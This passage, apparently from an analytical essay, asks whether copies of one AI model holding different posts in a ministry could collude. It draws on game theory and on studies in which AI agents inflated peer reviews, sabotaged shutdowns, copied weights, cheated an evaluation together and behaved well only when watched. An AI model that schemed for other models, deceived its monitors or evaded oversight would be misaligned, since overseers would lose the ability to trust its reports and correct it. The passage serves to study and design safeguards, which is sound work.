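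*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a setup in which a "critic agent" at a fictional company called OpenBrain has to grade another model's work or manage the files that contain its weights, the numbers that make up the model. If the critic does the job faithfully, the company will shut the other model down. The critic's instructions don't mention preventing the shutdown. The critic learns about the other model and their past dealings from documents it reads during the task.

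All eight models in the paper protected the other model in at least some trials. Some inflated its scores, some interfered with its shutdown or tried to save its weights, and some behaved properly only when they thought people were watching. The rates varied widely, and the highest came from particular models in particular conditions. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had a good history with in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights elsewhere in up to 97%. The models also protected peers that had been uncooperative, though less.

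Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused openly to do work that would lead to the other model's shutdown, and argued that the model deserved an appeal. A commander could handle an open refusal much more easily than an inflated score, because the commander would at least know to find another reviewer. Song told Kahn that she didn't know why Haiku was so open about it when most of the other models were not.

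Of these studies, this one comes closest to the reviewer's post in the strike example, and Fortune (2026) reports the researchers' warning that such agents might be reluctant to flag system failures. But the critic acts alone. The model it protects does nothing in return and may not know it has been saved, so the study shows a biased monitor more than two instances working together. The experiment also varied how well the two models had got on in the past, not whether they were copies, so a ministry can't learn from these rates whether a reviewer would be more lenient with its own copy.

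Critics of earlier shutdown experiments have blamed the prompts. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind research published in March 2026 found that models schemed to preserve themselves largely because their prompts stressed the importance of achieving a goal. Without such language, the behaviour almost disappeared. Song replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. That answers the objection if the documents in the scenario didn't create similar pressure.

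A related objection is that the models didn't know what their overseers wanted. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that o3 and o4-mini, two older OpenAI models, never tried to avoid being shut down in more than 500 samples once the instructions made clear that shutdown took precedence. That work tested whether models protect themselves, so it bears on the Berkeley study only by analogy. But it raises the possibility that a critic would report accurately if clearly ordered to do so whatever happens to the other model.

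The Berkeley team has since tested this in a follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, which adds explicit instructions to comply, either in the company's policy document or in the user's prompt. The rest of its title, "in defiance of user instructions", indicates that the behaviour survived in some form. The follow-up also replaces fictional company names with real ones and makes the critic choose between the other model and a trusted human partner. Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied the other model's weights when the team used commercial agent software. The result is therefore less likely to be an artefact of laboratory software, though the company and the impending shutdown were still invented.

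The cause remains unclear. According to Kahn, the paper lists as possible causes role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models. An outside replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers have released versions from successive stages of training. The strength of the effect hardly changed across those stages, although the form of misbehaviour did, so the later stages probably didn't create the effect in that model. However, the earliest version tested had already had some training on how to respond to users, and a small open model may be a poor guide to Gemini 3 Pro.

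### What explains the cooperation?

The most convincing explanation for the Hugging Face attack and DeepMind's cheats is that many instances faced the same obstacle and stood to gain from the same shortcut. Peer influence then spread the behaviour. Training to work with other agents probably helps to explain how OpenAI's agents made contact. There is little evidence that they shared a lasting hidden aim, but these cases could not have ruled one out.

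Part of the evidence for a shared incentive is which agents got involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed with each other. An agent with a task it could solve had little reason to work with others, while agents with impossible tasks could all use the same general way of cheating. DeepMind's first-come rule likewise gave every agent a reason to cheat once others had started. In Anthropic's experiment with three programming languages, where one instance's success meant failure for the others, copies fought each other instead.

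The studies compared here differ in many ways besides the incentive, and none of them changed the incentive alone. Ballestero and colleagues did so in their test of matching answers, but they used harmless questions and gave the models no rule to break. An incentive also doesn't explain the result of the shutdown study, since the critic had nothing obvious to gain by saving another model.

Peer influence is easiest to see in agents that changed course. OpenAI describes an agent that paused after recognising that it should not act against an outside company's systems. Another agent, which no human had put in charge, then posted a go-ahead, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Anthropic's groups were also poor at resisting a mistaken consensus when no cheating was involved. In this test, Anthropic gave four agents a set of shared facts that pointed to the wrong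 choice. Each agent also received facts that the others lacked, and these pointed to the right choice. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time over 400 episodes, while groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

According to METR, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack joined it. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 ever took part in the exchange. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the others unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. The 90% figure may therefore be evidence of how readily agents that are already misbehaving encourage each other, and much weaker evidence of how a copy that is doing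 its job would respond.

OpenAI quotes some agents within this group that recognised the activity as unethical and left, and others that argued against particular steps or tried to stop a transfer of private data. In an essay published the same day as OpenAI's account, Anderson wrote that there was no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the group. OpenAI's account weakens at least the claim that none tried to stop it.

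Developers also train models to divide up a large job and pass parts of it to subagents, instances that work for another instance and report back. OpenAI believes that its agents generalised from this training, which rewards cooperation, to settings where they had no permission to communicate. According to OpenAI's technical report, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level over one training run, while more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This is some evidence for OpenAI's explanation, but cheating and probing for weaknesses rose during the same training, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from learning to work as subagents. A better test would be to train two versions of one model, one with this teamwork training and one without, and give both the same impossible tasks.

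Anderson notes that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. He thinks Anthropic probably trains its models in a similar way, and that confirming this would help show how readily the behaviour arises. Subagent training explains less about the cheating by DeepMind's agents, because the researchers gave them communication channels and told them to collaborate.

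A lasting hidden aim would be the most serious explanation for a state, because it could lead copies to act together even in posts where they shared no task. The available evidence mostly points to other explanations. The agents in the Hugging Face incident stayed focused on passing their evaluation, a modest aim for a group of that size. Greenblatt writes that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the automatic scorer. OpenAI found in preliminary tests that the model's tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers use. This suggests that the setting mattered a great deal.

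A model with hidden aims might also behave well in a setting that looked like normal, supervised use. The hundredfold drop can't rule this out, and some models in the shutdown study behaved better when they believed that people were watching. METR's inquiry also did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. Hidden aims are the least supported of the four explanations, but the incident does not disprove them.

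Anderson argues that misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts can still be very dangerous, because copies in the same context are likely to misbehave together. This seems a more immediate problem for a ministry than a long-term plot. Even if tests correctly showed that a model had no lasting aims of its own, its instances might all misbehave in the same week because officials had given them the same impossible deadline.

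### No test in a real chain of command

None of these studies put copies in the posts of a working military or bureaucratic hierarchy. DeepMind's agents had no ranks, and Anthropic's rival instances all had similar powers over the shared program. The critic in the shutdown study held a reviewing post, but in a fictional company and with no superior to question its verdict. OpenAI's agents took direction from each other, but they had improvised that arrangement.

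The test closest to a formal hierarchy was a version of Anthropic's game-building test in which one agent was chief executive and the others were told to take assignments from it. The groups had up to 80 agents and ran for 12 hours. The hierarchy made little difference, and the games were bad with or without it. Anthropic measured the quality of the games and how well the agents combined their code, not whether subordinates would follow the chief executive against the wishes of the humans who had set the task.

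A real chain of command could make cooperation against instructions either more or less likely. Instances with a clear list of people who may give them orders might ignore a go-ahead from a copy that is not on it. But if instances routinely gave each other orders, they would get used to obeying copies, and a subordinate instance might not be able to tell whether an order came from a commander or from the instance that passed it on. Secrecy rules would prevent a trick from spreading across the whole staff through anything like DeepMind's shared library, but they would also make it harder for objectors to discover that anything was wrong.

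The evidence also covers only short periods. DeepMind's run ended in about an hour and a half and the Hugging Face attack lasted days, whereas a planning staff may work on one campaign for months and keep records throughout. The group experiments also don't show how much the behavior depends on the instances being copies, because every agent in DeepMind's study ran the same model, as did all three instances in each of Anthropic's conflicts. In the Hugging Face incident, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity by Greenblatt's estimate. Instances of different models can therefore join the same effort, but nobody designed that mixture as a comparison.

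Researchers could learn more by running the same staff exercise many times, sometimes with copies of one model in every post and sometimes with different models. The officials in charge would forbid some action, and an instance with authority over the others would then order it. The researchers could check whether the reviewer objected less often to a copy than to a different model. They would also need people who could read the objections and act on them during the exercise, since DeepMind's researchers read their agents' complaints only after the run had ended.

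## Can copies coordinate without exchanging messages?

Copies of one model can choose the same city, letter or number without exchanging messages, and they do so more often than people. Working together against a ministry would be much harder, because each copy would have to judge from its own post that the others wanted the same thing and were about to act on it. Philosophers and game theorists worked on versions of this problem long before language models existed, and their answers depend heavily on what each party knows about the other.

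### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling asked his students where and when they would wait for a stranger in New York if the two couldn't talk beforehand. Many chose the clock in Grand Central Station at noon, according to the American Economic Association. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called such an answer a focal point, because it stands out enough for each person to expect the other to choose it. In a similar game, described in Econlib's *Thomas Schelling*, two people are rewarded if they name the same positive integer, and both typically say 1.

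Two strangers trying to meet in New York without communicating might both choose noon over eleven o'clock, only because each thinks the other is more likely to be there then. People find a focal point like this by drawing on what they have in common, such as some knowledge of New York. Copies of an AI have far more in common than two New Yorkers, because they went through the same training.

Ballestero and colleagues measured how much this helps. In November 2025 they asked each of 16 language models 12 open-ended questions, repeating each question 50 times under each of three sets of incentives, or 28,800 queries in all. They also had 301 people in the United States each answer all 12 questions under one set of incentives. No instance could see another's answers. The agreement rate is the chance that two answers drawn at random match.

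| Pair | No reward for matching | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies match more often than people mostly because their answers are more alike even without a reward for matching. The reward raised the match rate by 14 percentage points for copies and 17 for people. It also changed the models' answers. When they could name any positive number, they chose 1 in 5.8% of answers without the reward and 78.8% with it. People also choose 1 in Econlib's example. Copies did much worse than people when the goal was to give different answers, presumably because an obscure answer that occurs to one copy tends to occur to the other.

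Some models differed widely from the averages. Gemma 3 27B agreed with itself about 92% of the time whatever the incentive, and Claude 4 Sonnet matched its copies less often when matching was rewarded (79%) than by default (89%). Longer reasoning may explain some of the average rise from 58% by default to 72% when matching was rewarded, because both prompts that mentioned a reward included an instruction to think thoroughly and the default prompt didn't. It can't explain the gap between 72% and 27%, because both of those prompts included the instruction.

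### The twin prisoner's dilemma

A copy risks nothing by naming a city, but one that helps to hide a bad plan may fail at its own task or get caught. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) describes a choice in which each party would like the other to make the sacrifice. Two separated prisoners may each take a thousand dollars. Declining the money earns a prisoner nothing but gives the other a million dollars. In the table, prisoner A's payoff comes first.

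| | B takes the thousand | B declines |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the thousand | $1,000, $1,000 | $1,001,000, $0 |
| A declines | $0, $1,001,000 | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 |

Suppose the prisoners are so alike that each expects the other to choose as he does. Under causal decision theory, an agent weighs only what its act will bring about. A's choice has no effect on B's, and in either column A ends up a thousand dollars richer by taking the money, so A should take it. Under evidential decision theory, an agent also weighs what its act is evidence for. If A declines, that is a sign that B is declining too. With p as the probability that the two choose alike, A's expected payoffs are

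declining: p × $1,000,000

taking: $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000

Declining has the higher expected value once p exceeds 0.5005. At p = 0.9 it is worth $900,000, against $101,000 for taking. The two theories therefore give different answers even when the prisoners' choices match only slightly more often than chance, so the disagreement matters for imperfect copies too.

Lewis argues that the prisoner's dilemma between similar players is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a visible thousand dollars but receives a million only if a predictor has foreseen that the player will leave the thousand. The other prisoner fills the predictor's role by being similar to the player. José Luis Bermúdez disputes that the two problems are the same, and *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) defends Lewis.

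Lewis would take the thousand no matter how alike the prisoners were, because his choice doesn't affect whether the million arrives. Leslie (1991) thought that Lewis had failed to accept the force of his own points. Leslie argued that if a man with an exact double throws a stone, he makes certain that the double throws one too. He called this "quasi-causing", and granted that it isn't true causation but thought it just as good for guaranteeing that things get done.

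Hofstadter (1985) reached a similar conclusion in *Metamagical Themas* without assuming exact doubles. Two children who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without influencing each other. He argued that ideal reasoners in the same situation will likewise all reach the same answer, so each should ask which answer is best if everyone gives it. He called reasoners superrational if they think this way and can rely on one another to do so.

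In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter reported asking 20 friends to choose once, without conferring, whether to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other 19. Each would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. One defector, Scott Buresh, had noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and guessed that about a third of the others would cooperate. He was nearly right, but he treated his forecast as a fixed fact about other people and defected. A copy could likewise predict the other copies' choices very well and still not cooperate with them.

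Which theory an AI follows matters more to a ministry than which theory is correct. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When not told about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When told, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and in its written reasoning it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, as Lewis would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80% but never at similarities above 90%, which neither theory explains. Each figure is based on only ten samples.

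The models that cooperated mostly gave selfish reasons. As the score rose, arguments like Hofstadter's became more common in their reasoning, while concern for the other player's welfare stayed rare. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding, from its tests of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models express attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. If that trend continues, copies of future models may be more willing to rely on each other.

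### What must each agent know about the other?

Superrational players assume that the others reason as they do. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz replaced this assumption by having each player submit a computer program that reads the other's source code before it acts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates his definition, under which two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

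The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. If both submit this program, a player who switches to a different one drops from 3 to at most 1, because the programs no longer match and the other one defects. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so mutual inspection makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

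Exact matching also fails easily. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), two programs that rely on it defect against each other if one is in C++ and the other in Python. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that doesn't need a match. With a small probability it cooperates outright, and otherwise it simulates the other program and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one simulated program cooperates outright. That ends the chain, and both cooperate. With three players, the simple version may never finish, because each simulation starts nearly two more on average.

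Instances of a language model normally can't read each other's weights or instructions, so none of this describes a ministry very well. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) requires agents to know much less about each other. Each agent sees one number, a credible measure of how differently the two agents' policies handle the current decision. Each sets a threshold in advance and cooperates if the number is no higher than that threshold.

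In one example, the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both players set a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate. If one player lowers theirs to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1. With the payoffs above, that player's agent now defects 20% of the time, which gains the player 0.2, but the other agent defects 10% of the time, which loses the player 0.3. The change leaves the player 0.1 worse off overall, so neither player has a reason to move away from 1.

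This arrangement is stable because the number changes when one party cheats. A "same model" label isn't enough, because it wouldn't change if one instance received new instructions.

Stable cooperation was also hard to learn. When Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks against each other in a more complicated dilemma, 26 runs generally ended in mutual defection. When they first trained each network to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation. These were simple networks in an artificial game, but the result suggests that copies won't necessarily learn to cooperate this way unless training rewards them for working with copies. Developers may provide some of that reward when they train models to work with subagents.

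The theory also assumes that people outside the game choose each program because it serves their interests. In a ministry, those people are the developer and the officials, who would be very unlikely to choose a policy under which the copies cooperate against them. Such a policy would have to arise by accident in training or through tampering.

### Four premises of a silent plot

The case for worrying about copies in different posts can be put as an argument with four premises:

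1. The copies share an aim that conflicts with what their overseers want.
2. Each recognises that copies of itself hold the other posts.
3. They read the situation alike, so they agree on when to act and what each should do.
4. Each expects enough of the others to join.

If all four conditions hold, every copy has a reason to act without exchanging messages. In the experiments above, the researchers supplied the aim and described the same situation to every player. In a ministry, however, copies in different posts have different instructions and information, and any of them may suspect that it is being tested.

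A shared aim would help a plot more than any amount of evidential reasoning. Lewis's prisoners face a dilemma because each wants money for himself. Copies that all cared about the same outcome, such as keeping an operation going, would have no reason to leave the sacrifice to someone else. They would only have to settle on the same plan without communicating, which is Schelling's problem, and copies are good at that. GPT-5.4 mini's steady defection would then give little reason to expect the plot to fail.

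But different instructions give copies different aims. A reviewer told to find faults succeeds by finding them, and copies with incompatible tasks have sabotaged each other in Anthropic's tests. An aim that the drafter, assessor and reviewer shared despite their different instructions would probably have to come from training, and there is little evidence that current models have such an aim. Different information weakens the premise of a shared aim less, though it can lead copies with the same aim to act differently. A copy that suspects it is being tested keeps its aim but has a reason to hide it.

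Preventing recognition may achieve little, although it looks easier because officials could just not tell an instance which model holds the next post. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that the other player was an identical copy, average agreement changed by no more than about two percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln, which found that cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other to reason as it did, not on whether the two were the same model.

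Models are also poor judges of which other models resemble them. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated based on similarity scores that supposedly came from random die rolls or coin tosses. Models that read another model's explanations sometimes rated it as much more similar to themselves than a comparison of their answers justified. An instance in a ministry might therefore mistake a different model for an ally and reveal that it is trying to collude. If it suspects a test, it also has reason to doubt what its instructions say about the other posts, since testers do invent such details.

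The premise that copies read the situation alike seems to me the weakest in a ministry with strict secrecy rules, and Hofstadter's letter shows why.

Hofstadter wrote his letter so that all 20 friends would have the same picture of their situation, but AI instances in different posts at a ministry don't share one. Kundu and colleagues note that an exact copy would need the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. The instances that draft and review are certain to share only the base model. When Ballestero and colleagues gave instances different human personas, agreement moved closer to human levels, so even a few lines of background make copies less alike.

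Copies in different posts also have to act differently. In the strike example, the drafter would have to understate a danger and the reviewer would have to let it pass, so each has to guess what it would do in the other's post, with a file it may not have read. If an assessor knows from the images that the building is a grain store but the plan calls it a depot, it can't easily tell whether the drafter has made a mistake or is inviting it to collude. Job titles might help a little by indicating who does what, a cue that players in the experiment lacked when they had to choose differently from each other. A suspicious detail visible in only one post could also convince that instance, but not the others, that it is in a test.

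An instance finds it harder to expect enough others to join as the number of posts grows. Hofstadter describes a game, invented by his friend Bob Wolf, in which 20 people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is best if everyone does it. But then one player reflects that somebody might waver, notices that this thought is itself a kind of wavering, and realises that the other 19 are probably having it too. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt", and thinks that cleverer players would succumb to it faster.

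Kundu and colleagues found that cooperation became very hard to sustain with more than two players, and their mathematical model of similarity explains why. With two players and a similarity of 0.9, an equilibrium falls short of the best common outcome by at most 10% of the range of possible payoffs. With ten players at the same similarity, that limit rises to about 61%.

An instruction to report irregularities would add to each copy's doubt about whether the others would collude, even if most ignored it, because any one of them might obey. Differences in information would also add to that doubt, since a copy can't be sure that the others have seen what it has. Suspicion of a test may be the strongest deterrent, because a copy that suspects one will expect the others to suspect it too, and they may all hold back. This protects the ministry only while the suspicion lasts, and it makes good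 behaviour in a test weak evidence of what the copies would do once they were confident that the situation was real.

### Joining and reporting

Suppose a plot needs all ten posts, and each copy would join with probability 0.9. If the copies decide independently, all ten join with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If they effectively make one shared choice, the probability is 90%.

Suppose 100 copies learn of a plot and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the probability that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If they all make the same choice, the probability is 5%. The middle column below assumes the copies make the same choice half the time and decide independently the other half.

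| Outcome | Independent | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten join | 35% | 62% | 90% |
| At least eight of ten join | 93% | 91% | 90% |
| At least one of 100 reports | 99.4% | 52% | 5% |

Sharing a choice doesn't help every plot, since one that can spare two of its ten members does slightly better if the copies choose independently. The loss of reports is the larger effect in this example, and it would hurt a ministry that relied on many instances being able to notice something.

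A joining probability of 0.9 is also very high for a model that has passed any serious testing. At a probability of 0.01, ten copies choosing independently would all join only once in 10²⁰ cases, while ten copies with a fully shared choice would all join 1% of the time.

The column that applies depends on where the probability comes from. A 5% chance of reporting could mean that any instance of the model, in the same situation, reports about one time in twenty because its output is partly random. A hundred copies would then be close to independent, and at least one would almost certainly report. Or it could mean that officials think there is a 5% chance that this model is the kind that reports, in which case nearly all the copies would report or nearly none would. Real copies seem to fall between these two cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 made different choices in response to the same prompt, and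 DeepMind's agents split over whether to cheat.

A ministry could roughly test whether copies choose independently by running the same scene a hundred times. About five reports would suggest randomness within the model. No reports would be more worrying, because that would happen only about 0.6% of the time if each copy independently had a 5% chance of reporting. The test would still miss any cue that the testers hadn't included and that every copy in service might respond to in the same way.

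## Do the checks that restrain officials restrain copies?

States divided command, intelligence and inspection among different officials long before they had AI. This division restrains officials because they have rival interests, fear exposure and take a risk each time they invite a colleague into a plot. Possibly none of this applies to copies of one model holding the same posts. But a state can test and replace copies in ways it could never use on officials.

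### Rivals and witnesses

James Madison gave the classic argument for dividing power in *Federalist 51* (1788), one of the essays urging Americans to adopt their constitution. He wanted each branch of government to have the means to resist the others and a personal motive for doing so, because he didn't expect good character to keep officials within their powers. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. An intelligence chief whose standing depends on accurate assessments has a selfish reason to object when planners call a grain store a depot.

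The economists Laffont and Tirole (1989) make a similar argument in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*. They point out that if officials wanted exactly what the drafters of a constitution wanted, limits on officials' authority could only do harm. Limits make sense because the drafters can't rely on officials to share their aims and can't foresee every decision officials will face.

Both reasons apply to AI instances. But giving two copies different job titles doesn't give them different ambitions. Instructions can do so to some extent, since Anthropic's copies fought each other when their tasks were incompatible, and a ministry could tell a reviewer that its job is to find faults. This rivalry is weaker than the human kind in that it depends on the reviewer following its instructions, and the ministry is worried that it might not. An intelligence chief protects their career without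 being told to.

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons relies more on witnesses than on ambition. The United States doesn't let anyone be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each member of a pair must know the work well enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. An officer who wanted to misuse a weapon would have to sound out a partner who might report the conversation. If one officer in a thousand would be willing to misuse a weapon, both officers in a random pair would be willing about one time in a million. For two copies of an AI in the same situation, the figure could be between one in a million and one in a thousand, depending on how strongly their choices are correlated.

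Rulers who fear their own army often set up rival forces outside its command, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police. For *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin used data on 110 countries from 1960 to 2010 to study this practice. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed where rival forces existed, but creating a new force made an attempt more likely in the following year, because it threatened the army's resources and status. A state that adds an AI monitor to a staff of AI instances probably won't provoke that kind of resentment, but it also won't gain a guard with good reason to fight a coup that would end its privileges.

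Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) treats a coup as a coordination problem. Most officers would rather be on the winning side than fight their comrades, so plotters try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded, often by seizing a radio station and announcing it. Copies may need less convincing if each already expects the others to choose as it does. They may also be easy to convince, as was the agent that accepted another agent's go-ahead in the Hugging Face incident.

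### The price of an honest supervisor

In 1986 Jean Tirole published a model of what it costs to stop a supervisor from making a private deal with the person being supervised. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee 2009) explains it in detail. In the model, a principal owns an enterprise, an agent does the work, and a supervisor reports on the agent. The agent knows whether conditions are good or bad, but the principal sees only the final output. When conditions are good, the agent could slack off and blame bad conditions for the result. To prevent this, the principal has to pay the agent more than the work would otherwise require, and economists call the excess a rent.

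The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the conditions. If the supervisor reports it honestly, the principal can stop paying the rent whenever there is proof that conditions are good. The supervisor can't forge proof but can hide it, so the agent has a reason to pay the supervisor to hide proof of good conditions. Tirole assumes that the two can make a binding deal that the principal never sees, so they behave like a single player.

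The principal can respond by rewarding the supervisor for producing the proof and by shrinking the agent's rent, so there is less to share. A smaller rent weakens the agent's incentive, so the agent works less. The reward can also be expensive, because it depends on proof turning up and a cautious supervisor will want extra pay for an uncertain income, though the principal loses nothing if the supervisor doesn't mind risk.

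Suppose that concealment is worth 100 to the agent. If the whole of a bribe reaches the supervisor, the state must offer 100 to match it, and it gives away everything that honest supervision saves. But many favours, such as a lavish dinner or a promised job, cost more to give than they are worth to receive. Laffont and Tirole assume that a benefit worth s to the official costs the briber (1 + λ)s, where λ measures the waste. With D as the value of concealment, the most that the official can get is

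D / (1 + λ)

If half of any bribe is lost in transfer, λ is 1 and the official can get 50, so the official must gain at least 50 from reporting honestly. Laffont and Tirole suggest that λ would be higher if officials were public-minded and disliked taking favours, or if they changed posts often and had less time to build trust with anyone who might offer favours. If λ rose to 4, a reward of 20 would be enough.

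None of this helps against a copy that wants what the drafter wants. If the reviewer itself values keeping an operation going at 100, it loses 100 by reporting honestly. The drafter doesn't have to pay the reviewer, so there is no waste to increase and no relationship to disrupt by changing posts. The state would have to offer a reward that the reviewer values at more than 100, at least twice the earlier figure, and it isn't obvious what that reward could be.

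A copy with no stake in the operation may be safer than an official in the same post, because it has no use for money that would tempt a poorly paid customs inspector. Rewards can still affect AI instances, though. The agents in the Hugging Face incident went to great lengths for a passing score, so a model trained to get high scores might respond to a score for honest reports. But those agents were trying to cheat, and a reviewer that earns points for each fault it reports might invent faults.

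Fear of losing a job also reduces how often anyone has to check. In Laffont and Tirole's model, an official earns a salary s and loses it if an outside watchdog proves that the official lied. With b as the value of the bribe to the official and y as the probability that the watchdog investigates, lying stops being worthwhile once y reaches

b / (b + s)

| Salary at risk (s) | Bribe (b) | How often the watchdog must investigate |
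|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 20% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 0 | 50 | 100% |

The last row is closest to an AI instance, which has no salary to lose. Unless it values something else that officials can take away, only the certainty of being caught would deter it. Threats may still have some effect. A few of DeepMind's agents hesitated before cheating and went ahead only after seeing false proofs go unpunished.

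In Laffont and Tirole's model, the watchdogs are consumers, who investigate because a dishonest regulator would let a company overcharge them. When the regulator's decision doesn't affect the price, consumers have no reason to investigate, and the regulator always lies. With a secret strike plan, the people who live near the target have the most at stake, but they can't see the plan.

### A second supervisor

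A state could also set two supervisors against each other. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) show that this can work even if both are corruptible. In their model, the state sends both supervisors to inspect the same agent at the same time, and each learns the truth and gets proof of it. If their reports differ, the state rewards the one who presents proof and punishes the other.

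Suppose again that the agent gains 100 from concealment, and that bribes now arrive in full. With two supervisors to pay, the agent can offer each at most 50. The state sets both the reward and the punishment at 60. The table lists the first supervisor's payoff first.

| | Second reports the truth | Second lies |
|---|---|---|
| First reports the truth | 0, 0 | 60, −10 |
| First lies | −10, 60 | 50, 50 |

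Each supervisor does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. The state doesn't have to pay the reward, because the reports agree. Kofman and Lawarrée conclude that the cost of a second supervisor is the likely reason the arrangement isn't more common. They add that the supervisors must be unable to communicate, and that collusion becomes more likely if they play the game repeatedly.

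With AI, adding a second instance costs almost nothing. But two supervisors who both lie get 50 each, while two who are both honest get nothing, so they face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means lying. Most of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated when told that the other player was very similar. A copy that treats its own choice as evidence of the other's would lie if it thought the chance that they would choose the same was above about 58%. Raising the reward to 100 and the punishment to 1,000 would raise that threshold to about 95%, but only if the copy cared about the reward or the punishment.

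The state can save money by sending a second supervisor only some of the time, after the first has reported that there is nothing to find. Kofman and Lawarrée show that, with reasonable limits on rewards and punishments, this fails if the state always or never tells the supervisors which of them came first. It works if the state sometimes tells the second supervisor and the agent doesn't know when it has. A second supervisor who knows that the first has already lied can earn a reward by exposing the lie, and so demands a large bribe. The agent can't afford it after paying the first supervisor.

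A ministry could easily adopt this procedure, because it decides what each instance reads. It could tell only some reviewers that an earlier reviewer has passed the plan. But the procedure works by making the agent run out of money, so it would do little against copies that need no payment to collude.

### Outside auditors and divided offices

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) compares two kinds of auditor. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager they audit, while external auditors are honest but expensive. The best contract may combine routine internal audits with random external ones.

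Random rechecking works better on copies than most checks designed for officials. Suppose AI instances review every plan and human analysts recheck a random 5% from the original images. If the copies hide a serious problem in 40 plans over a year, the analysts have about an 87% chance of drawing at least one of those plans (1 − 0.95⁴⁰), though they still have to recognise the problem. Finding one concealment by a copy is a reason to recheck everything the same model has reviewed, whereas finding one corrupt human inspector is little evidence about the others.

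The same paper warns that a heavier penalty for the manager makes concealment worth more, so the manager can offer the auditor a larger bribe. If exposure costs the agent in the earlier example another 60, concealment is worth 160. Half of any bribe is lost in transfer, so the supervisor must gain at least 80 from honesty.

The inflated scores in the Berkeley shutdown study suggest that AI reviewers may also give overly favorable reviews, even when nobody offers a bribe. A ministry might get franker reviews if officials responded to a bad verdict by rereading the plan before deciding anything about the model that wrote it. This is a guess from one line of experiments, but it would be easy to try.

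States can also divide the information needed for supervision among several supervisors. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) finds that splitting tasks and sources of information among self-interested regulators can reduce each one's freedom to make harmful deals. A regulator who knows only part of a company's situation has less to offer in such a deal. In some circumstances, competition between the regulators also makes it cheaper for the state to prevent these deals.

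Copies with a shared aim probably won't compete as officials do, but limiting what each one knows should still restrain them. If one instance sees only the thermal images and another only the intercepted messages, neither can be sure what the other will report, and neither can shape the whole assessment alone. The drawback is that the ministry will miss some connections, since an analyst with both files might notice a contradiction that neither instance can see. Someone also has to combine the two reports, and if a third copy does it, much of the separation is lost.

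### Penalties, confessions and rotation

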